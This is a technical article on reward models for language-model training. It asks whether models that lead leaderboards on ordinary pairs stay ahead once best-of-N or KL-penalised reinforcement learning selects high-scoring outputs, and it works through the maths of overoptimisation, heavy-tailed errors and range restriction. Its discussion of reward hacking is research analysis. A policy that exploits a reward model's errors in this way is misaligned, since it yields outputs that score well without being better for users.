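# Do reward models keep their ranking on high-reward outputs?

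## Reward models, how they are ranked, and what optimisation does to their inputs

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good the response is. Developers of language models need one because most of what they want from a response (helpfulness, clarity, sound advice) has no formula. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. So developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores to improve a language model. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

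The score stands in for the *true reward*, which is the quality the developers care about, such as human judgement or a check that an answer is correct. Human labels are expensive, so many experiments replace the human judges with a large "gold" reward model and treat its scores as the true reward. Researchers call the language model that writes the responses the *policy*.

Developers can use leaderboards to choose among many reward models. These leaderboards rank the models on ordinary pairs of responses. Optimisation then picks out responses with unusually high scores, which are rare in those pairs. A reward model that leads on ordinary pairs might therefore not lead on high-scoring responses.

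### Training on preference pairs

Most reward models are language models with one part changed. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a small linear layer turns the network's final internal state into a single score. The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the chosen response:

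P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network so that the judges' actual choices become probable. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. If training widens a correct gap from 1 to 3, the loss drops to 0.05, leaving little to gain from that pair. The strongest corrections therefore come from pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order.

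The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The training pairs also don't determine the score of a response unlike anything in the data, so the network's score for such a response is an extrapolation.

### How leaderboards rank reward models

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Ai2's *RewardBench*, the first public leaderboard for reward models, used this measure, on which guessing gives 50%. Some later benchmarks use a stricter version. In *RMGAP* (2026), "best-of-N accuracy" requires the preferred response to outscore every alternative. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ranks reward models mostly on prompts with one correct and three incorrect responses, where guessing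 gives 25%.

A reward model's accuracy can change with the distribution of output pairs used to measure it. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy as an average over a stated distribution of pairs, and they warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's responses differ a lot from those the policy writes during training. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, so misordering two poor answers lowers accuracy as much as ranking a bad answer above an excellent one.

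Theoretical work defines ordinary data more precisely than benchmarks do. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, define "typical" outputs as samples from the starting policy, and measure a reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about two such samples. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) similarly requires the score to correlate with true reward on samples from a base policy. Public benchmarks only approximate this because their responses come from many different models. Below, *typical distribution* refers to both kinds of data, since neither concentrates on high scores.

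### Two ways of using the scores

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt from the policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. With N = 1, this gives the policy's ordinary output, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved the output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response drawn from the new policy π, they divide its probability under π by its probability under the starting policy π₀, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

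For best-of-N there is a short formula. Give each response a quantile u between 0 and 1, its position in the reward model's scores for that prompt. Ordinary samples spread evenly over the quantiles, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1), which piles up near 1. The average of log u under that density is −1/N, so the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) comes to

KL = log N − (N−1)/N

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance that the returned response is in the top 1% of scores |
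|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

The last column uses the fact that the winner misses the top 1% only if all N samples miss it, which happens with probability 0.99^N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64 about half of all selections come from above the 99th percentile, yet a defect there barely changes a benchmark average because the region is so small.

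Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when every response has a probability far below 1/N². Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, unlike one-word answers.

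Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, shifts probability towards the higher scores, and repeats. To keep the policy near its starting point, developers commonly subtract a penalty, so that the algorithm maximises

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The exact solution to this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The smaller β is, the more a difference in score changes the odds between two responses. At β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds against another by e^20, or about 485 million. Actual training runs may end far from the exact solution. Still, the contrast with best-of-N is large, because best-of-N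 can multiply a response's probability by at most N, a bound Sriraman and Block use in their proofs.

Best-of-N and pairwise accuracy depend only on the order of a reward model's scores, so doubling every score changes neither. In reinforcement learning, however, doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Two reward models with identical accuracy can therefore change a policy by very different amounts at the same β.

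### Overoptimisation

Both methods change the distribution of responses that the reward model scores. Statisticians call this covariate shift when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. A reward model may track true reward closely on samples from π₀ but badly on best-of-N outputs, even though all of those outputs were drawn from π₀.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. This does no harm within the usual range of lengths. But selecting answers by score produces longer and longer ones, and the score keeps rising even after the extra length stops improving them.

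*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines *overoptimisation* as a regime where raising the reward model's score strictly lowers true reward. This is narrower than the everyday use of "reward hacking". It excludes cases where the score rises quickly and true reward rises slowly, because optimisation is still helping even though the score overstates the progress.

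### The order of responses and the order of reward models

A reward model ranks responses, and a leaderboard ranks reward models. Whether a ranking survives is a question about the order of the reward models. Overoptimisation concerns the order of responses, which may stop matching the true order at high scores. If every reward model on a leaderboard degrades in this way by a similar amount, the leaderboard's order can stay the same. The leaderboard's order can also change without overoptimisation, if true reward keeps rising under every model but rises fastest under one that ranked low.

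An invented case with five responses to one prompt, V to Z, shows how accuracy and selection can disagree.

| Response | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| W | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| X | 3 | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| Y | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Z | 1 | −0.5 | 0.9 |

The five responses form ten pairs. Reward model A orders eight of them correctly; its only error is scoring X too high. Reward model B orders seven correctly, and all three of its mistakes are among the poor responses X, Y and Z. A leaderboard would put A first, with 80% accuracy to B's 70%. But best-of-5 with A returns X, whose true reward is 3, while best-of-5 with B returns V, the best of the five.

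### Three places to test a reward model beyond typical data

A reward model's *score tail* is the set of responses it scores highest, such as its top 1% for each prompt. If we take the top two of the five responses in the example, A's score tail is X and V, and B's is V and W. Because the tails contain different responses, pairwise accuracy within them is a poor way to compare the two models. A reward model whose top 1% contained only excellent answers in random order would have an accuracy of 50% there and still be very useful. It is fairer to compare the mean true reward of each model's score tail, which is 4 for A and 4.5 for B.

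The *quality tail* consists of the responses with the highest true reward, so it is the same for every reward model. In the example it is V and W, and both models order that pair correctly. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the main difficulty of reward modelling is in this region, where a model has to distinguish excellent responses from merely great ones. Such responses are scarce in samples from the starting policy, so the team obtained them from stronger models.

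A quality-tail test contains only good responses, so it cannot reveal a mediocre or terrible response with a top score, which matters a great deal for selection. In the example, the quality tail leaves out X, the one response that A gets badly wrong. The score tail omits excellent responses that the reward model underrates.

Some outputs are so rare that the starting policy would almost never produce them. If a response has a one-in-a-trillion chance per sample, best-of-64 raises that to at most 64 in a trillion, and no test set of practical size drawn from the starting policy will contain it. Reinforcement learning can reach such outputs gradually, because each update begins from the policy left by the previous one. Gao and colleagues observed that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-N, which stays close to the initial policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization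 in Post-Training* (2026) also distinguishes best-of-N, which always samples from the base model, from policy optimisation, in which the responses come from a learner whose range of outputs changes as it trains.

To test a reward model on these outputs, a researcher has to get them from an already optimised policy, a different model or a deliberate search. Their quality and their scores can each be high or low. They overlap with the quality tail when the researcher takes excellent answers from a stronger model, but a reward model that does well on those answers may not do well on the strange ones that optimisation produces.

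### The question stated exactly

Suppose the prompts and starting policy are fixed, and reward model A has higher pairwise accuracy than reward model B on a typical distribution. Four separate questions follow.

- Do the responses that A scores highest have a higher mean true reward than the responses that B scores highest?
- Among the responses with the highest true reward, does A order pairs correctly more often than B?
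- On outputs that the starting policy would almost never produce, does A order pairs correctly more often than B?
- Does optimisation against A end in higher true reward than optimisation against B?

If B leads on any of these, we call it a *rank reversal*. The answers can differ. In the five-response example, A leads on all pairs, the two models tie on the quality tail, and B leads on the score tail and after best-of-5.

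The last question can be answered only once the method and amount of optimisation are fixed. For best-of-N, that means using the same N for both reward models, and for reinforcement learning, the same training recipe. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to equate the amount of optimisation across the two methods, because the two methods use it so differently. The amount can change which reward model does better. When best-of-N draws two of the five responses at random and keeps the higher-scored one, A is slightly better, with a mean true reward of 3.7 against 3.6 for B. With three draws, B is ahead by 4.3 to 3.7.

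## Why the result of optimisation depends on the top-scored outputs

In the five-response example, reward model B overtook A as N grew, even though A ordered more pairs correctly. For best-of-N, whether this happens, and at what N, depends on one curve for each reward model.

### The best-of-N identity

For a given prompt, each possible response falls at some quantile u of the reward model's scores. The reward model's *calibration curve*, Q(u), is the mean true reward of the responses at quantile u. Where the curve rises, higher-scored responses are better on average, and where it falls, they are worse.

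Let V(N) be the mean true reward of the response that best-of-N returns. Suppose the first of the N draws lands at quantile u. It wins if the other N−1 draws all land below u, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N draws can be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the calibration curve over that density gives

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this identity and credit its set-up to Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The identity assumes independent draws and negligible ties. The curve for many prompts is the average of their individual curves.

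With N = 1, all scores have equal weight, so V(1) is the ordinary mean. With N = 2, the top 1% of scores has 2% of the weight, compared with 47% for N = 64. As N grows further, V(N) approaches the height of the curve at its right-hand end.

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current winner. Gui and colleagues use this to write the gain from one more sample as

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1−u) dQ(u)

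The factor u^N(1−u) is the chance that the current winner lies below u and the new draw lands above it. It is largest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of adding a 65th sample depends mostly on whether the curve is rising or falling near the 98.5th percentile.

They also prove that V(N) can't have more turning points than the calibration curve Q(u). If Q(u) never falls, more samples never hurt on average. If Q(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, V(N) does the same. The same argument applies to the difference between two calibration curves, so as N grows, two reward models can't swap places more often than the curves cross.

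Khalaf and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that V(N) has at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but the curve Q(u) = 1 + u − 2u^10 + 0.5u^100 is a counterexample. V(N) rises from 1.32 at N = 1 to 1.34 at N = 2, falls to 0.42 around N = 150, then climbs to 0.47 by N = 1,000. Their result holds for single-peaked curves, which may cover most practical cases, but a measured decline doesn't by itself prove that a larger N would be even worse.

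### How much a defect at the top can change

Suppose two calibration curves are identical except in the top share d of scores. Best-of-N can only give different results if at least one draw lands in that share, which has probability 1 − (1−d)^N. The two values of V(N) therefore differ by at most

(reward range) × (1 − (1−d)^N) ≤ (reward range) × N × d

On a task where the true reward runs from 0 to 1, a defect in the top 0.1% of scores can change the result by at most 0.004 at N = 4, which is too small to show up in most evaluations. The limit rises to 0.06 at N = 64 and 0.63 at N = 1,000.

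Measuring V(N) up to some largest N therefore can't rule out a defect among even higher-scored outputs that leaves those measurements almost unchanged but ruins the result at larger N. Gui and colleagues prove a version of this in which V(N) eventually returns to the mean. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-n-reroll*, likewise conclude that results at low compute generally can't predict results at high compute. So you can't predict much about best-of-1,000 from a labelled pool of 32 responses per prompt without assuming something about the shape of the curve beyond N = 32.

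### Pairwise accuracy measures best-of-2

Consider a prompt whose answers are either right (true reward 1) or wrong (0), and let m be the share that are right. Draw two answers at random and keep the higher-scored one. With probability m² both are right, and the choice doesn't matter. With probability 2m(1−m) one is right and one is wrong, and the reward model picks the right one with a probability equal to its pairwise accuracy. So

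V(2) = m² + 2m(1−m) × accuracy

accuracy = (V(2) − m²) / (2m(1−m))

Accuracy on random pairs from one prompt is therefore best-of-2 performance on a different scale. Best-of-2 performance weights the calibration curve by 2u, which is spread across the whole range of scores. Since V(2) − m = m(1−m)(2 × accuracy − 1), best-of-2 beats a single sample exactly when accuracy exceeds one half. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the same fact to separate what happens at small N from what happens at large N.

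With graded rewards, the gain from best-of-2 depends on how far apart the two responses are in true reward, as well as on how often the reward model orders them correctly. The gain is half the average gap in true reward, counting the gap as positive when the reward model orders the responses correctly and negative when it doesn't. Mistakes between responses of very different quality therefore reduce the gain the most.

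Prompts with m near one half supply the most right–wrong pairs, so accuracy pooled over random pairs gives them the most weight. Putting the average m and the average V(2) into the formula therefore won't generally give the pooled accuracy.

RewardBench 2 uses one correct and three incorrect responses per prompt, which is closer to best-of-4 restricted to draws with exactly one correct answer. This tests the reward model on somewhat higher-scored outputs than pairs do, but on much lower-scored outputs than best-of-64 does.

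### Two curves that cross

Here are two invented reward models for a prompt where half the answers are right.

- Model A has Q(u) = 0.210 + 0.6u up to u = 0.98, and 0.3 above that.
- Model B has Q(u) = 0.35 + 0.3u throughout.

Both curves average 0.5 because both models score the same answers. A's curve is twice as steep as B's over 98% of the range, but only 30% of the answers A ranks in its top 2% are right.

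For B the integral gives V(N) = 0.35 + 0.3N/(N+1). For A, integrating the two pieces separately gives

V(N) = 0.210 × 0.98^N + 0.6 × N/(N+1) × 0.98^(N+1) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.98^N)

| N | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 0.651 | 0.590 |
| 16 | 0.635 | 0.632 |
| 17 | 0.630 | 0.633 |
| 32 | 0.552 | 0.641 |
| 64 | 0.434 | 0.645 |

From the row for N = 2, A's accuracy is (0.590 − 0.25)/0.5, or 68%, and B's is (0.550 − 0.25)/0.5, or 60%. A leaderboard would put A well ahead, and A is the better choice for best-of-4. But A's result peaks at N = 7, B takes the lead at N = 17, and from N = 44 A does worse than picking an answer at random.

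The defect barely changes A's pairwise accuracy, which would have been 70% instead of 68% if A's line had continued to the top. But it lowers V(64) from about 0.80 to 0.43.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar defect into the scores of real outputs. They generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, set the score equal to the true reward for most of them, and made the two inversely related among the top-scored responses. As N grew, true reward under best-of-N rose and then fell. When only the top 5% had the defect, a softer form of selection beat best-of-N by about 10% from N ≈ 50. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how often real reward models have such a defect.

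### What makes the curve fall

A common simple model treats the score as the true reward plus an independent error. For very high scores, how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger matters more than their typical size.

A right answer (true reward 1) with score s has an error of s − 1, while a wrong answer (true reward 0) with the same score has an error of s. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the odds that an answer with score s is right are p(s−1)/p(s), where p is the density of the error. The table compares a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, a Laplace error with scale 1 (whose tails fall exponentially), and a Student t error with three degrees of freedom (whose tails fall more slowly, as a power law).

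| Score | Right, Gaussian error | Right, Laplace error | Right, Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

Under Gaussian error, an error of 10 is far less likely than one of 9, so a score of 10 is strong evidence of a right answer. Under Laplace error, each extra unit makes an error less likely by the same factor, so a score above 1 is no stronger evidence than a score of 1. Under the heavy-tailed error, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so an enormous score mostly reflects an enormous error and is almost no evidence of whether the answer is right.

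Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true reward. With Gaussian errors, V(N) keeps improving towards the best available reward. With Laplace errors, it levels off between the mean and the best. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the mean, so if any amount of selection helps, there is a best finite N. They also show that if the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, the calibration curve never falls, whatever the distribution of true rewards. For any other error density, some two-valued true reward makes the curve fall somewhere.

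The highest of N Gaussian errors grows only like √(2 log N), so each further gain takes many more samples. Under Student t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the remaining advantage over random choice shrinks roughly like N^(−1/ν). Gui and colleagues calculate that when half the answers are right, the best N is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5. With ν = 30, the factor N^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 at N = 512, and the decline comes only at far more samples than anyone would draw.

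A closer match between score and true reward on ordinary data delays the decline and makes it smaller, but doesn't change which of these cases applies. Conversely, mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones makes the true reward eventually return to the mean.

### Errors that are larger on bad responses

If a reward model's errors are independent of response quality, even endless selection can at worst bring the result back to the mean. Selection with real reward models can do worse, because their errors may depend on quality. For example, a reward model might score good answers consistently but bad ones erratically, rating most of them low and a few very high.

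Suppose half the answers are right. Scores for right answers follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and scores for wrong answers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Pairwise accuracy is then 71%. An answer that scores 2 has a 69% chance of being right. The chance falls to 50% at a score of about 3.5, which 0.8% of answers exceed, and to 12% at a score of 5. As N grows without limit, best-of-N therefore returns a wrong answer almost every time.

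If scores are Gaussian, the log density at score s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread. When right and wrong answers have the same spread, this term cancels, and the answers with the higher mean dominate at high scores. When the spreads differ, the squared term outgrows everything else at high scores, so the answers with the wider spread dominate whatever their mean. Gui and colleagues prove that with Gaussian errors of unequal spread, best-of-N ends up selecting outputs at whichever level of true reward has the widest errors. If that level is below the mean, selection does worse than chance. One of their simulated reward models moves towards this outcome despite a pairwise accuracy of 83%.

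Yano and colleagues estimate when the damage sets in. The highest of N Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log N) standard deviations. Write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong answers' scores. Setting the two highest scores equal gives

μ_c + σ_c√(2 log N) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log N)

N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

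The formula applies when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers have the larger spread. In the example it gives e², about 7. The table adds three other reward models, with σ_c = 1 throughout.

| μ_c − μ_w | σ_w | Pairwise accuracy | Turnover N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 71% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 90 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 87% | 2,981 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 75% | about 5 × 10²¹ |

With the 80%-accurate model, wrong answers start to dominate the top-scored outputs at around a hundred samples, while with the 75%-accurate model this never happens in practice. Accuracy depends mainly on the gap between the mean scores of right and wrong answers. The number of samples at which wrong answers start to dominate is extremely sensitive to a small difference between the spreads of those scores, and that difference is hard to see in pairwise results.

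N* is the N at which the highest score among wrong answers typically matches the highest among correct ones, so it isn't the best N. It also doesn't account for the share of answers that are correct. If only one answer in fifty is correct, there are many more wrong answers that could score highly, so the top scores match at a smaller N. The √(2 log N) approximation is also crude for small N, so the 7 in the first row is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

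The reverse can also happen. If correct answers have a lower mean score but a larger spread than incorrect ones, the reward model's accuracy is below one half, and best-of-2 does worse than a single sample. Someone choosing from a leaderboard would discard this model. But with enough samples, the chance that best-of-n selects a correct answer rises towards 100%.

The accuracy of a label-free estimate depends on its assumption about which responses fill the tail, because scores alone can't reveal which answers are right. Models A and B in the crossing example could produce the same distribution of scores, and then no one could tell from the scores alone which model fails at N = 64. Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping Gaussians to unlabelled scores and assume that the one with the higher mean consists of correct answers. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail of the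 scores separately for each prompt, using the Hill estimator, a standard tool for heavy-tailed data.

### The same weighting under a KL penalty

The exact solution of KL-penalised training multiplies each response's probability by exp(score/β). Zhang and colleagues worked out what this does to a reward model that orders some responses wrongly. They assume that true reward r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the starting policy, and that the score is a function f(r) which is again uniform between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 1 then has two parts. The KL divergence from the starting policy is

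KL = ((1/β − 1)e^(1/β) + 1) / (e^(1/β) − 1) − log β − log(e^(1/β) − 1)

and the mean true reward after training is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The KL divergence doesn't depend on f, so reward models with different mistakes move the policy equally far at the same β and can be compared there. In the second formula, f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the response at score quantile u, which is the calibration curve again. The formula is the best-of-N identity with the weight u^(N−1) replaced by e^(u/β), and both weights grow towards u = 1.

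At β = 0.05 the KL divergence is 2.0 nats, about the same as for best-of-20. Khalaf and colleagues found an even closer match when N is one plus a Poisson random variable. Best-of-N then reaches the same average score as the exact KL-penalised solution with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence, again for uniform scores.

Zhang and colleagues compare two kinds of mistake. In "top c% wrong", the reward model reverses the order of the best c% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. In "worst c% wrong", it reverses the order of the worst c%. The table gives the mean true reward from their formula for "top 10% wrong" and "worst 90% wrong".

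| β | KL (nats) | Perfect order | Top 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.842 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.980 | 0.919 | 0.974 |
| 0.005 | 4.3 | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.995 |

The reward model that reverses the order of the top 10% of outputs has 99% pairwise accuracy, because only 1% of random pairs have both members in the top tenth. The reward model that reverses the order of the bottom 90% has 19% accuracy. At β = 0.02, the model with the bottom 90% reversed already gives the better policy, despite its much lower accuracy. This supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that ordering the best responses correctly is enough for effective training.

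Their formula only partly supports their other claim, that performance collapses when the reward model is inaccurate among the best responses. With the ranking of the top c% reversed, the result tends to 1 − c as β goes to zero. For c = 10%, it peaks at about 0.925 and declines to 0.90, because the highest-scored response is still better than 90% of all responses. A collapse needs a much larger c or a different kind of mistake. In "top c% wrong", the score tail and the quality tail contain the same responses in a different order. Model A in the crossing example performs badly because its score tail contains mostly wrong answers, which reordering the best responses cannot cause.

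The theorem's assumption that true reward is uniformly distributed is harmless when quality varies continuously, because any continuous measure of quality can be replaced by its percentile. The mean true reward then becomes a win rate against the starting policy. But the assumption excludes tasks where answers are only right or wrong. If the score depended on true reward alone in such a task, it would rank every right answer above every wrong one, rank them all the other way round, or give them all the same score, so a reward model couldn't have 70% accuracy.

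The assumption that the score depends only on true reward is unrealistic, even for graded quality. It means that two equally good responses always get the same score, which rules out a preference for length, the standard example of a reward model's mistake. The second formula doesn't need this assumption if f⁻¹(u) is replaced by Q(u). It then holds for any reward model whose scores are uniform, noisy or not, and the KL formula stays the same.

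The assumption that scores are uniform matters, because KL-penalised training, unlike best-of-N, depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. If the scores are instead Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the exact solution at β = 0.05 raises the average score by 20 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 200 nats, compared with 2 for uniform scores. No training run would get near that, and the starting policy would almost never produce responses that score so high.

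### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the extreme version of this problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from that policy arbitrarily close to zero.

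When scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence from the starting policy by producing an extremely high-scoring response on rare occasions and otherwise changing nothing. Suppose the chance of a score above t under the starting policy is t^(−3). A policy that raises the probability of scores above 10,000 to one in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats. With Gaussian scores of standard deviation 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. When the error is what makes the scores heavy-tailed and true reward is light-tailed, such a policy has no more true reward, in the limit, than the starting policy. The KL penalty is supposed to keep training where the reward model is reliable, but it is very small for this change.

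Light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward are much less harmful. The factor exp(score/β) splits into exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β), and the average of exp(error/β) is the same at every level of true reward. The exact solution therefore reaches the same mean true reward as training on a perfect reward model at that β, though it moves further from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has no upper bound, its mean grows without limit as β shrinks. These results require the average of exp(error/β) to be finite, but for Laplace errors it is infinite once β is no larger than their scale.

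These proofs show which policies exist or are optimal, but training may find others. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both score and KL divergence than to settle on the low-KL policies in their theorem. The construction also fails if the score is bounded.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models by scoring thousands of random token sequences and chatbot responses, and by searching directly for high-scoring sequences. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one plot was ambiguous and the search couldn't cover all possible sequences. Light tails don't explain why Gao and colleagues repeatedly observed overoptimisation, since light-tailed independent errors shouldn't cause it.

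Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In one of their examples, true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but it has a standard deviation of 2 for middling responses (true reward between −1 and 1) and is zero for all others. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, and selecting ever higher scores brings the mean true reward back to 0. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that the reward models Gao and colleagues trained had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones don't.

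## What happens to a comparison of models when only the best outputs are tested

An easy way to test reward models on good responses is to take an ordinary test set and keep only the best responses, such as the top 10%. This selection alone changes the results, even though the models and the remaining responses are unchanged. Psychologists had the same problem when checking how well entrance tests predict performance, because they could usually observe only the people who had passed.

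### Range restriction

During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces let 1,036 men into pilot training regardless of their test results. In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) compared the whole group with the 136 men who would have met the entry standards in force at the end of the war.

| Test | Correlation with success, all 1,036 men | Correlation with success, 136 qualified men |
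|---|---|---|
| Composite score used for selection | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The composite was the best predictor in the full group, but two individual tests predicted better among the qualified men. Thorndike warns that results from so few men are unstable. Still, we should expect lower correlations because the qualified men all had high composite scores, so differences in score could explain less of who succeeded. Psychologists call this *range restriction*.

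Karl Pearson derived the size of the effect in 1903. To apply his result to reward models, suppose that a model's score is a straight-line function of true reward plus noise, with the same amount of noise at every level of quality. Measure both score and true reward in standard deviations, and let r be their correlation. The slope of the line is then r, and the noise has variance 1 − r². Keeping only the best responses shrinks the standard deviation of true reward to a fraction k of its original value, while the slope and the noise stay the same. The variance of the scores is now r²k² from true reward plus 1 − r² from noise, so the correlation becomes

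r' = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The table applies this to two reward models, A and B, when true reward is normally distributed.

| Responses kept | k | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Both models look much worse after the cut, but A stays ahead. Rearranging the formula shows that this must happen:

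r' / √(1 − r'²) = k × r / √(1 − r²)

The cut multiplies each model's ratio of signal to noise by the same k, so it can't change their order.

Pairwise accuracy falls for the same reason. If scores and true rewards are jointly normal, accuracy on random pairs is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which gives 80% for A and 75% for B. On pairs from the top 10%, accuracy drops to about 65% and 61%. Two responses differ in true reward by an average of 1.13 standard deviations in the full set but only 0.44 in the top 10%, so the same noise in the scores puts more pairs in the wrong order.

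Language models used as judges also do worse on close pairs. *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026) measured how often Claude Opus 5.5 correctly ranked two candidates by a known property. Its accuracy was near chance when the two values were similar and rose to about 65% when they differed most. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that close pairs dominate the usual measures of a judge's reliability even though mistakes on them do little harm to the overall ranking, and recommends reporting results by the size of the gap.

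Low accuracy on pairs of the best responses therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model is especially weak there. A fairer check would compare those pairs with pairs of poorer responses that are equally far apart in quality.

### What a real reversal needs

In the next example, the cut is at the 90th percentile of true reward, and the accuracies are invented.

| Pair | Share of random pairs | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
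|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the bottom 90% | 81% | 80% | 75% |
| One on each side of the cut | 18% | 95% | 95% |
| Both in the top 10% | 1% | 50% | 70% |
| All pairs | 100% | 82.4% | 78.6% |

A leads by almost 4 points overall and trails by 20 points at the top.

Range restriction can't explain why reward model A leads overall but B leads among the best responses, because if noise were the same at every quality level, A would still lead at the top. For two responses of similar quality, accuracy depends on how steeply the average score rises with quality, relative to the noise at that level. B can overtake A only if this ratio is higher for A over most of the range and higher for B among the best responses. The noise might grow with quality in A but not in B, or A might give nearly the same high score to every competent answer.

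Both models can get worse on the best outputs without changing rank. If the noise doubles among the top 10% for both of the normal models above, A stays ahead. If it doubles only for A, A's accuracy on top pairs drops from 65% to 58%, below B's 61%. A's accuracy on all pairs falls by just over one percentage point, so A would keep its place on a leaderboard.

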